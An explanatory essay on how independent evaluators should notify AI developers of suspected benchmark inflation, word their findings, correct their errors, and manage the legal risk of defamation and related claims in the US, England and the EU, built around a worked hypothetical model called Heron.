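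Security researchers set firmer deadlines. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally publishes a software flaw 45 days after it receives the report, and Google's Project Zero normally gives the maker 90 days to fix one, or seven if attackers are already using it. Long notice protects users because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Delaying publication doesn't make an inflated score less harmful, so a 90-day wait would mostly benefit the developer.

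Exam bodies face the most similar problem when a score looks too good. Brian Dalton, a New York student, raised his SAT score by 410 points in 1991, and handwriting examiners concluded that someone else had taken the second test. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the exam, proposed to cancel the score. Its rules allowed him to submit evidence, retake the test or go to arbitration. Dalton showed that he had been ill during the first exam and had then taken a preparation course, and a supervisor and two students said they had seen him at the second. In 1995 New York's highest court found that ETS had broken its contract by failing to consider this evidence in good faith. The court ordered ETS to consider it but did not order ETS to release the score.

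Two features of the ETS process suit AI. ETS could cancel a score because it doubted the score was valid, without having to prove that the student cheated. It also offered a retest, and an evaluator could offer to test the same frozen version of a model on new questions. A good result would be evidence that the original score was not inflated, though it would not show that the model had never seen the old questions.

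### What the notice should contain

The notice should give the allegation in the words the evaluator intends to publish, such as "We plan to report that Heron scores seven points lower on new questions than on the public benchmark." A company can't respond usefully to a statement as vague as "We have concerns about your benchmark results."

After stating the allegation in the notice, the evaluator should present the evidence and the method, including the model version, the dates, the settings and the number of models and tests tried. The evaluator should then ask specific questions. Larkspur could answer "Which tools and token limit did you use for the 84% result?" or "Did you search the training data for these questions, and what did you find?" much more easily than "Did you cheat?" The notice should also include a deadline, a contact person, a request to preserve relevant records and a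 statement that the evaluator will publish even if Larkspur doesn't reply.

The evaluator doesn't have to hand over a private test set, because a developer that received all 500 new questions could train its next model on them, even by accident. The evaluator can send 25 questions it will never use again, with Heron's answers, and let an independent expert inspect the rest in confidence. It can also give the developer a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the test file. If anyone later changes a question, the file will no longer produce the same code.

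Safety tests may contain dangerous material. A Canadian paper, as summarized by UK AISI, argues for maximum transparency but accepts withholding data on chemical, biological or cyber hazards. Evaluators should also protect the names of confidential sources. But they shouldn't rely on evidence that they can't describe well enough for the accused developer to answer.

### How long to wait

Five working days are usually enough for a discrepancy, since the developer should know which settings it used. Two weeks is reasonable for exposure or inflation, and a month if the evaluator asks the company to search its training data or interview staff. These periods are judgments, but they fall within or near the GAO's range. The evaluator can grant one short extension if the developer says what it is doing with the time, but not if it says only that its lawyers are reviewing the matter.

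The evaluator should give the developer less notice when people are about to rely on the score. If a hospital will choose a medical model on Friday, the evaluator may only be able to give two days' notice, and a narrow warning is better than a full accusation. The evaluator may also have to make a statement early after a leak.

Skipping notice is harder to justify. One good reason is a specific risk that the developer would destroy evidence or expose a source. Another is that the developer has already disclosed the facts, as Cursor did in its footnote about Grok 4.5, and the evaluator adds no allegation. An evaluator that skips notice should explain why, contact the developer when it publishes, and promptly add any reply. Seeking comment has legal effects, so the evaluator should get legal advice before sending the notice.

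Even when notice works, it gives the developer time to prepare a publicity campaign or alter the model, which is another reason to save the evidence before giving notice.

### A right to reply is not a right to approve

A right to reply lets the developer point out errors and add its own account while the evaluator decides what to publish, whereas a right to approve lets the developer stop publication.

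AI companies and evaluators argued over this boundary in autumn 2026. Two unnamed people told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 13 October 2026). A month before the article appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence".

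The companies' main reason was fear that evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. A person who knew about earlier dealings told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. Some experts said that without agreed standards or laws, the companies could dictate how others examine their systems.

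Both companies disputed parts of this account, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that new firms need its approval for their reports until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said that it normally removes confidential details and that evaluators can disclose any large cuts. The two people who had described the talks said that, until at least 5 October, both companies wanted strict control. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

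Anthropic's reason for approving new firms' reports is weak. An inexperienced evaluator may well misunderstand a model, but Anthropic can correct that in its comments without controlling the conclusion.

More than 100 researchers and leaders of evaluation organizations set out their terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to keep full editorial control, and developers to redact only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety, and to do so within a time limit. They also want evaluators protected against retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding. They say an evaluator should not have other significant business with the company or accept payment that depends on the findings.

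Even a well-defined redaction right can let a developer remove much of the evidence. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and say which depended on redacted material, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

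Anthropic's redaction rights did not stop METR from disagreeing with it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. OpenAI had more power over METR's earlier report on GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had the right to approve that report.

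Later in 2026, OpenAI agreed to pilot projects with four evaluators, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The published terms of two pilots show how a contract can give a developer a chance to respond to a report but no power to approve it. Under Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of non-public information, but Transluce keeps editorial control. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version and can hear disputes. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research treats it as essential that it has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. According to Apollo's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

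These contracts would still make some accusations of gaming hard to publish. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said that managers knew a score was inflated, Apollo might be able to report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it might be unable to show that a company had picked the best of several private versions. An evaluator should check for such clauses before it signs, because better evidence is of limited use if it can't be published.

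### Weighing the answer

The evaluator should go through the developer's reply claim by claim, correcting any errors the developer identifies and testing any new explanation that can be tested. An unsupported denial belongs in the report but doesn't change the finding. Someone who did not write the draft should help judge the reply, because authors tend to defend their own work.

If the developer's reply changes the analysis, the evaluator should publish both the planned and the revised results. If the reply suggests worse conduct than the draft alleged, the evaluator has to send a second notice before adding the new charge. Replies can also improve a paper after publication, as when Arena disputed the claims about private testing and worked with its critics to amend them.

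### Choosing the words

The evaluator should claim no more than the evidence supports in every sentence about the developer, as well as in the headline, chart titles and social media posts. The examples below assume that the evaluator has the evidence they mention.

| Claim | Sample sentence |
|---|---|
| Discrepancy | "We measured 78% for Heron under the settings listed here, compared with the 84% that Larkspur reported, and we do not know why the results differ." |
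| Exposure | "Heron completed 300 of the 1,000 questions word for word, which is strong evidence that its training data included their text, though not of how the text got there." |
| Inflation | "Heron scored seven points lower on new questions of similar difficulty, while five other models changed by less than a point, so its benchmark score probably overstates its ability on new questions." |
| Responsibility | "Larkspur's records show that it found the questions in its training data on 3 March and advertised the score on 20 March without disclosing this." |
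| Intent | "Two days before the announcement, the manager who approved it wrote that leaked questions had raised the score and told staff to hide this from customers." |
| Overreach | "Larkspur cheated by making Heron memorize the exam, and its 84% is fake." |

The last sentence overstates the evidence. "Cheated" alleges intent, "memorize the exam" implies all 1,000 questions rather than 300, and "fake" suggests that Heron has no real ability in chemistry, although it answered 71% of the new questions correctly. Adding "may have" would not fix the sentence, because readers would still remember the accusation.

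The evaluator should describe the developer's response just as exactly. If Larkspur hasn't replied by 20 April, the report should say "Larkspur did not answer by 20 April", and it should say "Larkspur refused to explain" only if somebody there refused. Similarly, "Larkspur declined to share its training data" should not become "Larkspur is hiding its training data".

### Publishing and correcting

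The report's summary should include the developer's main answer next to the finding it disputes, because someone who reads only the first page won't see a reply in an appendix. If the full reply is long, the evaluator can link to it. The evaluator should also clearly mark its own comments on the reply.

The evaluator should release the prompts, answers, code, full list of tests and its dated analysis plan, so that others can check whether it followed the plan. It should also say which questions or hazardous material it withheld and who else has inspected them. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* adds that evaluators should explain why they developed a test and which contexts its results apply to. For Heron, that explanation would stop readers from treating a finding about one chemistry benchmark as a judgment of the whole model.

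Some mistakes will still be published. The British newspaper industry's Editors' Code requires editors to correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence, and evaluators should meet at least that standard. If the accusation appeared in a headline and on social media, the correction should too. It should also appear at the top of the report, with the date, the old statement and the new one. The evaluator should write to journalists and others who repeated the error. If the main finding fails, the evaluator should retract the report but keep the old version available with a clear retraction notice.

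If Larkspur retrains Heron on clean data and its score falls to 78%, the evaluator can add a dated update about the new version. The original report doesn't need a correction because it is still right about the old version.

### Heron from first test to correction

Suppose the university group tests Heron in early March and saves everything. It discloses that one member worked for a rival of Larkspur three years ago and keeps that member out of the final analysis. It registers its plan, and a second university repeats the tests with its own code and gets nearly the same results. On 6 April the group sends Larkspur a notice with four draft claims, 25 of the 500 private questions and a deadline of 20 April. Larkspur asks for another week to retrieve its filter logs, and the group agrees.

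The answer on 27 April is partly right.

| Draft claim | Larkspur's answer | What the group finds | Published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 84% score doesn't reproduce | Heron used a calculator tool, as an appendix to the announcement says | With the tool, Heron scores 83.6% | The group drops the claim |
| Heron completed 300 questions word for word | No dispute | No change | "Heron completed 300 questions word for word" |
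| The score is seven points too high | One of the 25 questions is ambiguous | Chemists who don't know which model is involved reject 20 of the 500; with the tool, Heron gets 374 of the other 480 right | "About six points too high" |
| Larkspur never checked its training data | Logs show that it removed 640 exact copies a month before release | The filter missed translated copies | "Larkspur searched for exact copies but missed translations" |

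The revised inflation estimate is 83.6 − 77.9 = 5.7 points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 10. The planned analysis gave 7 points, with an interval from about 2 to 12. The group publishes both and explains why it prefers the revised estimate. The five other models still score within a point of their benchmark results, and the second university confirms the new calculation.

The group publishes on 11 May and, in its summary, quotes Larkspur's view that Heron "practised on similar problems and did not depend on leaked questions". The group replies that its new questions can't completely separate these explanations. It therefore attributes the six points to "exposure or close practice", and it makes no claim about intent.

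The notice delayed publication by five weeks, while customers went on relying on a score that was probably inflated. It also kept two false claims out of the report. The group had assumed that Larkspur never checked its data, because the announcement didn't mention a check.

In June a reader of the released code finds that the group's script had accidentally included the endings of 14 short questions in the prompt. Heron had therefore completed 286 questions, not 300. The group puts the correction at the top of the report and changes the summary. It also posts the new number on the accounts where it announced the original one, and writes to the three newspapers that had printed the original number.

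## What can an accused company sue for?

Larkspur could sue the university group even if the group followed every step of that procedure. It could sue over what the group published or over how the group got its results. Its chances would depend on the country, the exact words and what the group knew when it published them. (General information of this kind is not legal advice, and an evaluator about to name a company should have a lawyer read the draft.)

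### Defamation and disparagement in the United States

A company that sues for defamation in the United States generally has to show that the defendant made a false factual statement about it to others, that the statement harmed its reputation, and that the defendant was at fault. For a private plaintiff, fault usually means carelessness. In *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), the Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs who sue the media over matters of public concern must prove the statement was false. The Court did not decide whether the same rule protects other speakers, but many lower courts have applied it to them.

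This burden matters a lot when the evidence is secret. If the group writes that Heron's training data contained the benchmark questions, Larkspur has to prove that it did not, and the group's lawyers can demand the relevant records if the case gets that far. A company that did train on the questions therefore takes a risk by suing, because the evaluator could obtain the evidence that the company had refused to share.

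A false statement about a product can lead to a separate claim, called product disparagement or trade libel. In New Jersey, the company must prove that the defendant maliciously published a false allegation about its product and that the allegation cost it money, according to the Third Circuit's *Pacira BioSciences, Inc. v. American Society of Anesthesiologists, Inc.* (2023). California's definition requires intentional disparagement and a financial loss, according to the Southern District of California's *Keely v. Skylab Apps, Inc.* (2020).

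Claims of discrepancy, exposure and inflation are about a model, so Larkspur would usually have to sue for disparagement and show that it lost sales. Claims of responsibility and intent are about the company, so Larkspur could sue for defamation. The boundary isn't firm, because readers may take "Heron's score is false" to mean that Larkspur lied.

### Public figures and actual malice

A public figure must prove actual malice, not just carelessness, by clear and convincing evidence. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court created this rule for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later extended it to other public figures. The judge in Francesca Gino's case applied it to Gino, a professor.

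Courts have no fixed test for when a company is a public figure. They consider how prominent it is, whether it sought attention on the subject, and whether the public was already debating that subject. OpenAI or Meta would very probably qualify in a dispute over benchmark scores, but a start-up that had published one score might not. Under *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), an evaluator can't turn a little-known company into a public figure by accusing it. New York requires actual malice in any suit over speech on a matter of public interest, which is more than the Constitution requires.

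Disliking a company isn't enough to prove "actual malice", so the term is misleading. Tashima (2002), in *Suzuki Motor Corporation v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.*, describes two ways to prove reckless disregard. The plaintiff can show that the publisher was highly aware that the statement was probably false, or that the publisher had obvious reasons to doubt the story and didn't act reasonably to resolve those doubts. Failing to investigate doesn't prove actual malice by itself, but deliberately avoiding the truth can.

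The harm from a missed safety problem may justify a warning even when the evaluator thinks there is only a 20% chance that the developer faked the test. But if the evaluator states the faking as fact while believing it is probably false, it comes close to the definition of actual malice. It can safely publish only what it believes, which is that nobody should rely on the score yet.

Asking the company for comment has a similar effect. An evaluator who never asks may seem to have avoided the truth. But if the company responds with convincing filter logs and the evaluator publishes the original charge anyway, the company has better evidence of actual malice than if the evaluator had never asked.

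The actual malice rule has survived a recent challenge. The lawyer Alan Dershowitz sued CNN for $300 million over its coverage of his remarks at President Trump's first impeachment trial, and after losing he asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Sullivan*. Whitehurst (2026), in *Supreme Court won’t revive Alan Dershowitz’s $300 million defamation suit against CNN*, reported that the Court refused to hear the case on 29 June 2026 without giving reasons. Justice Thomas (2026), in *Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc*, dissented with Justice Gorsuch and argued that the rule has no basis in the Constitution's text or history. A refusal to hear a case leaves the old rule in place without endorsing it, so *During final opinions week, the Supreme Court quietly upheld a free press precedent* (Bomboy, 2026) overstates the result. Four of the nine justices must agree to accept a case, and only two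 publicly wanted this one.

### Why "in my opinion" doesn't help

American courts don't let companies sue over pure opinions, but a speaker can't turn an accusation into an opinion by labelling it one. *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) concerned a newspaper column implying that a high-school wrestling coach had lied under oath about a brawl. The Supreme Court refused to create a general exemption for opinion and let the coach's suit continue. It reasoned that "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" can do as much damage as "John Jones is a liar", since both suggest that the speaker knows of facts showing Jones lied.

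By the same reasoning, "We believe Larkspur cheated" is hardly safer than "Larkspur cheated", since a reader will assume that the group knows something it hasn't published. "Heron completed 286 of the 1,000 questions word for word, and we conclude that its training data contained them" is much safer, because readers can see the whole basis for the conclusion and reject the conclusion if they find that basis weak.

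The disclosed facts must be true, and the evaluator can't leave out a known fact that would change the reader's mind. Readers must also be able to draw the conclusion from those facts. "Heron completed 286 questions, so Larkspur's managers ordered staff to add them" discloses a fact, but that fact isn't evidence of what the managers did, so readers may suppose that the evaluator has a source inside the company.

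### Loudspeakers and a car that tipped over

Consumers Union, the non-profit publisher of *Consumer Reports*, was the defendant in the two product-testing cases most like a dispute over a benchmark. In 1970 it reviewed a Bose loudspeaker and wrote that the sound of individual instruments tended to wander "about the room". A trial judge found that the testers had heard the sound move only along the wall between the speakers. The engineer said he had meant along the wall, but the judge didn't believe him, found actual malice, and awarded Bose about $115,000.

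An appeals court reversed the decision, and in *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984) the Supreme Court agreed, because the engineer's poor choice of words did not prove he knew they were false. The Court also held that appeal judges must examine the evidence of actual malice for themselves instead of deferring to the trial court. It did not decide whether disparagement suits require actual malice, because Bose had not contested that standard on appeal, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press points out.

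A careless sentence such as "Heron memorized the exam" might get the same protection if Larkspur is a public figure. If the company is not a public figure, the group would have to defend the sentence as reasonable as well as honest.

The second case began in 1988, when Consumers Union tested the Suzuki Samurai, a small sport utility vehicle that the press had already criticized for tipping over. According to Tashima, two test drivers took the car through the standard avoidance course 37 times without tipping it, and both rated it highly. A former employee testified that the magazine's editorial director then told one of them, "If you can't find someone to roll this car, I will." The technical director, who was not a test driver, then drove the car, and on his tenth run two wheels left the ground.

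Consumers Union then redesigned the course to reproduce that manoeuvre, with a sharper first turn. The Samurai tipped onto its safety supports on one driver's fifteenth run of the new course and on another driver's second. The other vehicles did not tip. *Consumer Reports* rated the car "Not Acceptable" and explained that it had changed the course.

Suzuki did not sue until 1996, after the magazine wrote in a short caption in its anniversary issue that the Samurai "easily rolls over in turns". A trial judge dismissed the case, but a Ninth Circuit panel revived it in 2002. The panel held that a reasonable jury could find that Consumers Union had "sought to produce a predetermined result", in a passage that the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press quotes. The panel's amended opinion, *Suzuki Motor Corporation v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc* (2003), kept that outcome. Thirteen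 of the court's judges voted against rehearing the case, and 11 dissented.

Judge Alex Kozinski argued in dissent that the magazine had told readers exactly what it did, so they could judge the test for themselves. On this view, even a rating based on a Ouija board would be protected if the publisher disclosed the method. He also defended the new course as ordinary science, because the standard course might have been too easy to reveal the fault and every other vehicle stayed upright on the harder one.

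The dissent has the better argument about experimental design. An evaluator who finds nothing on a standard safety test has good reason to try a harder one, as long as they also run it on other models and report both results. But Suzuki's case rested on more than the change of course. At a press conference, the technical director called the new course "benign", which he later conceded was inaccurate. He also said the other vehicles got through it with a "yawn", although one of them hit cones in three of its four runs. The US road-safety agency had also criticized the test method, and the panel faulted Consumers Union for not addressing the method's reliance on the drivers' steering.

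The panel found only that a jury could find that Consumers Union had rigged the test. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in November 2003, and the parties settled in July 2004. Neither side paid the other or admitted fault, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Consumer Reports and Suzuki settle defamation suit* (2004). In their statements, both sides agreed that Consumers Union never meant to say that the Samurai rolls over easily in "routine driving conditions". As in the chess player Hans Niemann's lawsuit, no court decided whether the accusation was true.

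The most practical lesson for an AI evaluator is to take care with internal messages. "If these prompts don't catch Heron, I'll find some that do" would look terrible in court, even if its author was joking. A dated analysis plan and a complete list of the tests are good evidence that the evaluator wasn't set on a particular result. The evaluator should also be careful when repeating an old finding in a talk or an annual review, because a one-line summary can start a new dispute while leaving out the explanation that protected the original.

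### When judges leave the argument to scientists

Courts have been more protective of scientific articles. In 2011 a medical journal published a comparison of treatments for premature babies with underdeveloped lungs. Chiesi, which made one of the treatments, had funded the comparison. The article associated a product made by a rival, ONY, with a 49.6% greater likelihood of death. ONY sued for false advertising and on related claims, alleging that the researchers had left out data on how long the babies stayed in hospital because those data would have shown that the groups weren't comparable.

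Judge Lynch (2013), writing for the federal appeals court in New York, rejected the suit in *ONY, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc*. He accepted that scientific conclusions are in principle true or false, but said courts should treat them like opinions if the data are genuine, the authors describe their data and methods accurately, and scientists legitimately disagree about the subject. The article had also disclosed its funding and main weaknesses. Chiesi could advertise the findings too, because ONY did not claim that the advertisements misstated them.

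Pacira, a drug company, lost a similar case ten years later. An anaesthesiology journal had published articles that found Pacira's painkiller "not superior" to standard anaesthetics. The company said the authors had picked unfavourable studies and combined them badly. The Third Circuit replied that those complaints were about whether the method was reliable, not whether anyone could prove the conclusion false in court. The readers were specialists, and the articles gave them the data, the methods and the limitations.

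Neither ruling protects invented data, and the Pacira court declined to give journals blanket immunity. It added that hiding a substantial conflict of interest may be evidence of actual malice. An evaluator that fails to disclose shares in a rival developer could therefore weaken its legal defence as well as its credibility.

Some commentators find the reasoning untidy. The Digital Media Law Project's *Distinguishing Fact from Opinion* argues that the ONY decision made an already unclear distinction even less clear. Tushnet (2023), in *Third Circuit follows Second in protecting medical journals against trade libel claims*, points out that courts treat scientific claims as factual in consumer advertising but as opinions when experts read them along with the details. That may be sensible, since experts can check a claim that a shopper would simply believe, but it means that a sentence that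 is safe to publish in a journal can be risky to repeat on a sales page.

These cases help AI evaluators with some claims more than others. Researchers disagree about how well contamination detectors work, so a conclusion like "our test suggests exposure" resembles the conclusions in ONY and Pacira. An allegation that Larkspur's staff deleted a log is an ordinary factual claim, even in a technical paper. Many AI findings also first appear in blog posts and on social media, where not all readers are specialists.

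### A rival's label and a security report

Companies that test their competitors take a greater risk. Malwarebytes, which sells software that detects harmful programs, flagged the products of its rival Enigma as "malicious", "threats" and "potentially unwanted programs", and Enigma sued. In June 2023 the Ninth Circuit held 2–1 that a computer-security company makes a claim closer to fact than opinion when it calls a competitor's software "malicious" or a "threat". "Potentially unwanted" remained an opinion (Tushnet, 2023, *The fact/opinion divide*).

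Enigma's main claim was under the Lanham Act, the federal law against false advertising, which doesn't require proof of actual malice. Back in the trial court, Malwarebytes argued that it had published its criteria, so reasonable customers would not think it was calling Enigma's products malware (Tushnet, *Is a free trial version “commercial speech”?*, 2024). Judge Edward Davila refused to dismiss the case in June 2024, according to MLex's *Malwarebytes fails to get US false-advertising suit by rival Enigma dismissed* (2024). That decision let the suit continue but did not establish that the labels were false.

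The Lanham Act covers only commercial advertising or promotion, so it is hard to use against a university. A developer that reports a competitor's "cheating" on the website where it sells its own model is at greater risk. Goldman, in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, strongly criticizes the trial court's decision, which relied partly on the free trials that Malwarebytes used to win paying customers. A developer that offers a free version of its model might face the same argument.

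A lawsuit from 2026 may show how much protection security researchers get when they are not criticizing a rival's product. On 30 December 2025 the security company Koi published a report on a Chinese hacking operation and listed a web domain belonging to MeetingTV, a small videoconferencing company, among the signs of an attack. Other security companies then blocked MeetingTV's sites. After MeetingTV complained, Koi removed the domain in February and wrote that there was no evidence connecting it to the hackers. MeetingTV sued in March, and in May it added Palo Alto Networks, which had bought Koi, as a defendant.

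MeetingTV blames an AI hallucination. It says the link depended on a browser extension that did not exist and that Koi never contacted MeetingTV before publishing, as TechRadar's *'The false attributions were the direct product of Koi’s unsupervised reliance'* reports. But its court filings contain no direct evidence that an AI system made the mistake, according to Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings*. Liability may depend less on the source of the error than on whether anyone at Koi checked the link before publishing it.

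The defendants argue that security research is protected speech, that the report never called MeetingTV the attacker, and that other complaints may explain the blocking. CTech's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI error* quotes a filing in which Palo Alto Networks calls the report "safety research, not competitive mudslinging". That distinction would separate the case from Enigma's. In early July 2026, Asokan (2026), in *Palo Alto-Owned KOI Security Accused Of Publishing AI Hallucinated Findings*, reported that MeetingTV was seeking compensatory and punitive damages. The defendants had by then asked the court to dismiss the case, and their request was still pending.

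Koi's correction did not repair the damage, regardless of who wins the case. MeetingTV's chief executive, Michael Robertson, says that there are hundreds of separate blocklists and that most of the companies he contacted did not reply or would not remove his sites. If an evaluator's finding feeds into leaderboards or purchasing systems, correcting it might not undo the damage either.

### Contracts and terms of use

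A true statement can still break a contract. If an evaluator signed a confidentiality agreement to get early access to Heron, Larkspur could sue over a leaked result without claiming that it was false. A developer's standard terms may also forbid automated queries or attempts to extract training data, which some contamination tests require.

Software companies have also used contracts to restrict the publication of benchmark results. In the early 1980s, David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published tests in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle then barred its customers from publishing benchmark results without permission. Other companies copied the restriction, which is known as a DeWitt clause.

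American law limits contract clauses that restrict publishing reviews or test results. In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, the maker of McAfee antivirus software, from using wording that forbade publishing reviews and benchmark results without its consent. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard-form terms that prevent individual customers from publishing reviews or "performance assessments". The Act has exceptions for material such as trade secrets. An organization that negotiated its own access agreement probably can't rely on it.

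Courts are also wary of companies that use contract claims to recover for reputational damage. In 2023, the social media company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate for collecting posts in breach of X's terms of use. The non-profit had used the data in critical reports, and X wanted compensation for the advertisers it had lost. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in March 2024, concluding that X was trying to punish the non-profit for its speech. X appealed. The decision is encouraging for evaluators, but ignoring terms of use is still risky. Larkspur could still close the group's account, or claim losses caused by the testing itself rather than the published criticism.

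### Early dismissal and the cost of winning

In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyers, so a company can punish a critic with a lawsuit it is bound to lose. Such a suit is called a SLAPP, or "strategic lawsuit against public participation". By September 1999, Consumers Union had reportedly spent more than $10 million defending itself against the car makers Suzuki and Isuzu, which together had spent more than $25 million. Kozinski pointed out that insurance doesn't solve this, because insurers raise premiums when publishers become riskier to insure.

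Most states have anti-SLAPP laws, though they vary widely. Under California's law, the defendant first shows that the suit concerns protected speech on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show a probability of winning, or the case ends. A plaintiff who is a public figure must support its claim of actual malice at this stage. When the wellness company OneTaste sued Netflix over a documentary, Netflix argued that OneTaste couldn't support such a claim, and a trial court struck out the case (Loeb & Loeb's *OneTaste Incorporated v. Netflix, Inc* (2025)). OneTaste appealed.

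California also makes a losing plaintiff pay the defendant's legal fees. In 2017 the programmer Bruce Perens wrote on his blog that customers of Open Source Security might be violating a software licence. The company sued for defamation. A judge found that Perens had given an opinion on an unsettled legal question and disclosed his reasons. The judge later awarded him about $260,000 in fees and costs, less than half of what his lawyers had requested. An appeals court upheld both decisions in 2020, more than two years after the company sued.

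California's anti-SLAPP law does not protect a company that makes factual claims about a competitor's products to promote its own sales. Federal courts disagree about how much of a state's anti-SLAPP law to apply. In *Bobulinski v. Tarlov*, Judge Oetken (2024) applied New York's mandatory fee-shifting rule when he dismissed a defamation suit against a television commentator, but other federal judges have declined to apply it. An evaluator sued over an accusation could therefore face small or ruinous costs, depending on the court.

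### England

English law puts the burden of proving truth on the defendant. If the university group published in England that Larkspur cheated, the group would have to prove it, and a detector that leaves a 46% probability of contamination would not be enough. The Defamation Act 2013 gives evaluators several protections that partly offset this burden.

Under section 1, a company must show that the statement caused or is likely to cause it serious financial loss. In *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants must establish harm from the statement's actual effects, not just from how damaging its words sound. A developer that kept all its customers after a critical blog post would struggle to meet this test.

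Section 2 gives the defendant a complete defence if the statement is substantially true. What the defendant has to prove depends on how the court interprets the words. English judges distinguish between saying that someone is guilty, that there are reasonable grounds for suspicion, and that there are grounds for an investigation. A defendant who wrote "Larkspur trained on the test to raise its score" has to prove that it did, while one who wrote "These results justify an audit of Larkspur's training data" has much less to prove, provided they didn't tell readers elsewhere in the article that the company is guilty.

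The section 3 defence of honest opinion applies if readers would recognize the statement as an opinion, if the statement indicates its basis, and if an honest person could have held the opinion on facts that existed at the time. The company can defeat the defence by showing that the defendant didn't hold the opinion.

The science writer Simon Singh tested an earlier version of this defence. He wrote in The Guardian in 2008 that the British Chiropractic Association "happily promotes bogus treatments" for several childhood illnesses, and the association sued him. A judge read this as a factual claim that the association was knowingly dishonest, which Singh had not meant and could hardly have proved. The Court of Appeal decided in *British Chiropractic Association v Singh* (2010) that he had expressed an opinion about the quality of the evidence, and the association dropped the case soon afterwards.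 The court also quoted an American judge's view that "scientific controversies must be settled by the methods of science", which Lynch later quoted in the ONY case.

Singh's victory helped the campaign for the 2013 Act, but his case also shows that a libel claim can depend on the meaning of one word. "Bogus" could mean "ineffective" or "fraudulent", just as "gamed" could mean "inflated" or "rigged".

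Section 4 protects a publication on a matter of public interest if the defendant reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. The defence can succeed even if the accusation is false. Courts look at what the publisher did to check the story, so saved outputs, a second team's results and giving the company a fair chance to reply all help. The reliability of safety scores is clearly a matter of public interest, but a publisher that alleged fraud based on one unvalidated detector would find it hard to argue that its belief was reasonable.

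Section 6 protects statements in scientific and academic journals if the editor and at least one independent expert reviewed their scientific merit. It also protects fair and accurate summaries of those statements. A claimant can defeat either protection by proving malice. Preprints and company blog posts don't qualify. The Act doesn't mention conferences, where AI researchers publish much of their work, so acceptance at one may not be enough.

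Winning is expensive in England too, because the loser normally pays most, but not all, of the winner's costs. A 2023 law created a way to dismiss SLAPPs early, but only if the speech concerns economic crime. The SPEECH Act, a 2010 US law, gives American evaluators some protection from English judgments. American courts won't enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as much as US law does or the defendant would have lost in an American court anyway. The Act doesn't stop English courts from enforcing a judgment against an evaluator with staff or money in London.

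### The European Union's directive

Defamation law varies between EU countries, but Directive 2024/1069 sets minimum protections against abusive lawsuits for journalists, researchers and others who speak on matters of public interest. Courts must be able to dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early, and the claimant must show that its claim has substance. Courts can also require the claimant to set aside money for the defendant's costs, order it to pay those costs, and penalize it for bringing an abusive case. Signs of abuse include excessive damages claims, several lawsuits over the same matter, and intimidation.

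The directive applies only to civil cases with cross-border implications. A case counts as domestic if both parties are based in the country where the court sits and everything else relevant to the case is there too. A French developer's lawsuit against a German university over a published audit would normally be covered, but a lawsuit against a French university in France might not be. The directive also does not change what counts as defamation, so an evaluator that made a plausible but false accusation would still need a defence under national law.

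Member states had until 7 May 2026 to put the directive into national law. Malta did so in 2024, but a year before the deadline most other states had no implementing law in force. If a state misses the deadline, its judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a defendant generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. An evaluator should therefore check whether the protections are in force in each country where it could be sued. Some governments also cover domestic cases, which the directive allows but doesn't require.

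### Four sentences about Larkspur

The table shows how these rules apply to four statements the university group might consider, assuming that the group has saved its evidence and that Larkspur is well known enough to count as a public figure in the United States.

| Sentence | United States | England |
|---|---|---|
| "Heron's published score did not reproduce under the settings listed below." | Low risk. Larkspur would have to prove the statement false and, for disparagement, show lost sales. | Low risk. The saved answers and settings should prove it true. |
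| "Heron completed 286 of the 1,000 questions word for word, so we believe its training data contained them." | Fairly low risk. This is an inference from facts that readers can check. | Fairly low risk. Honest opinion should apply, and the group may also be able to prove exposure. |
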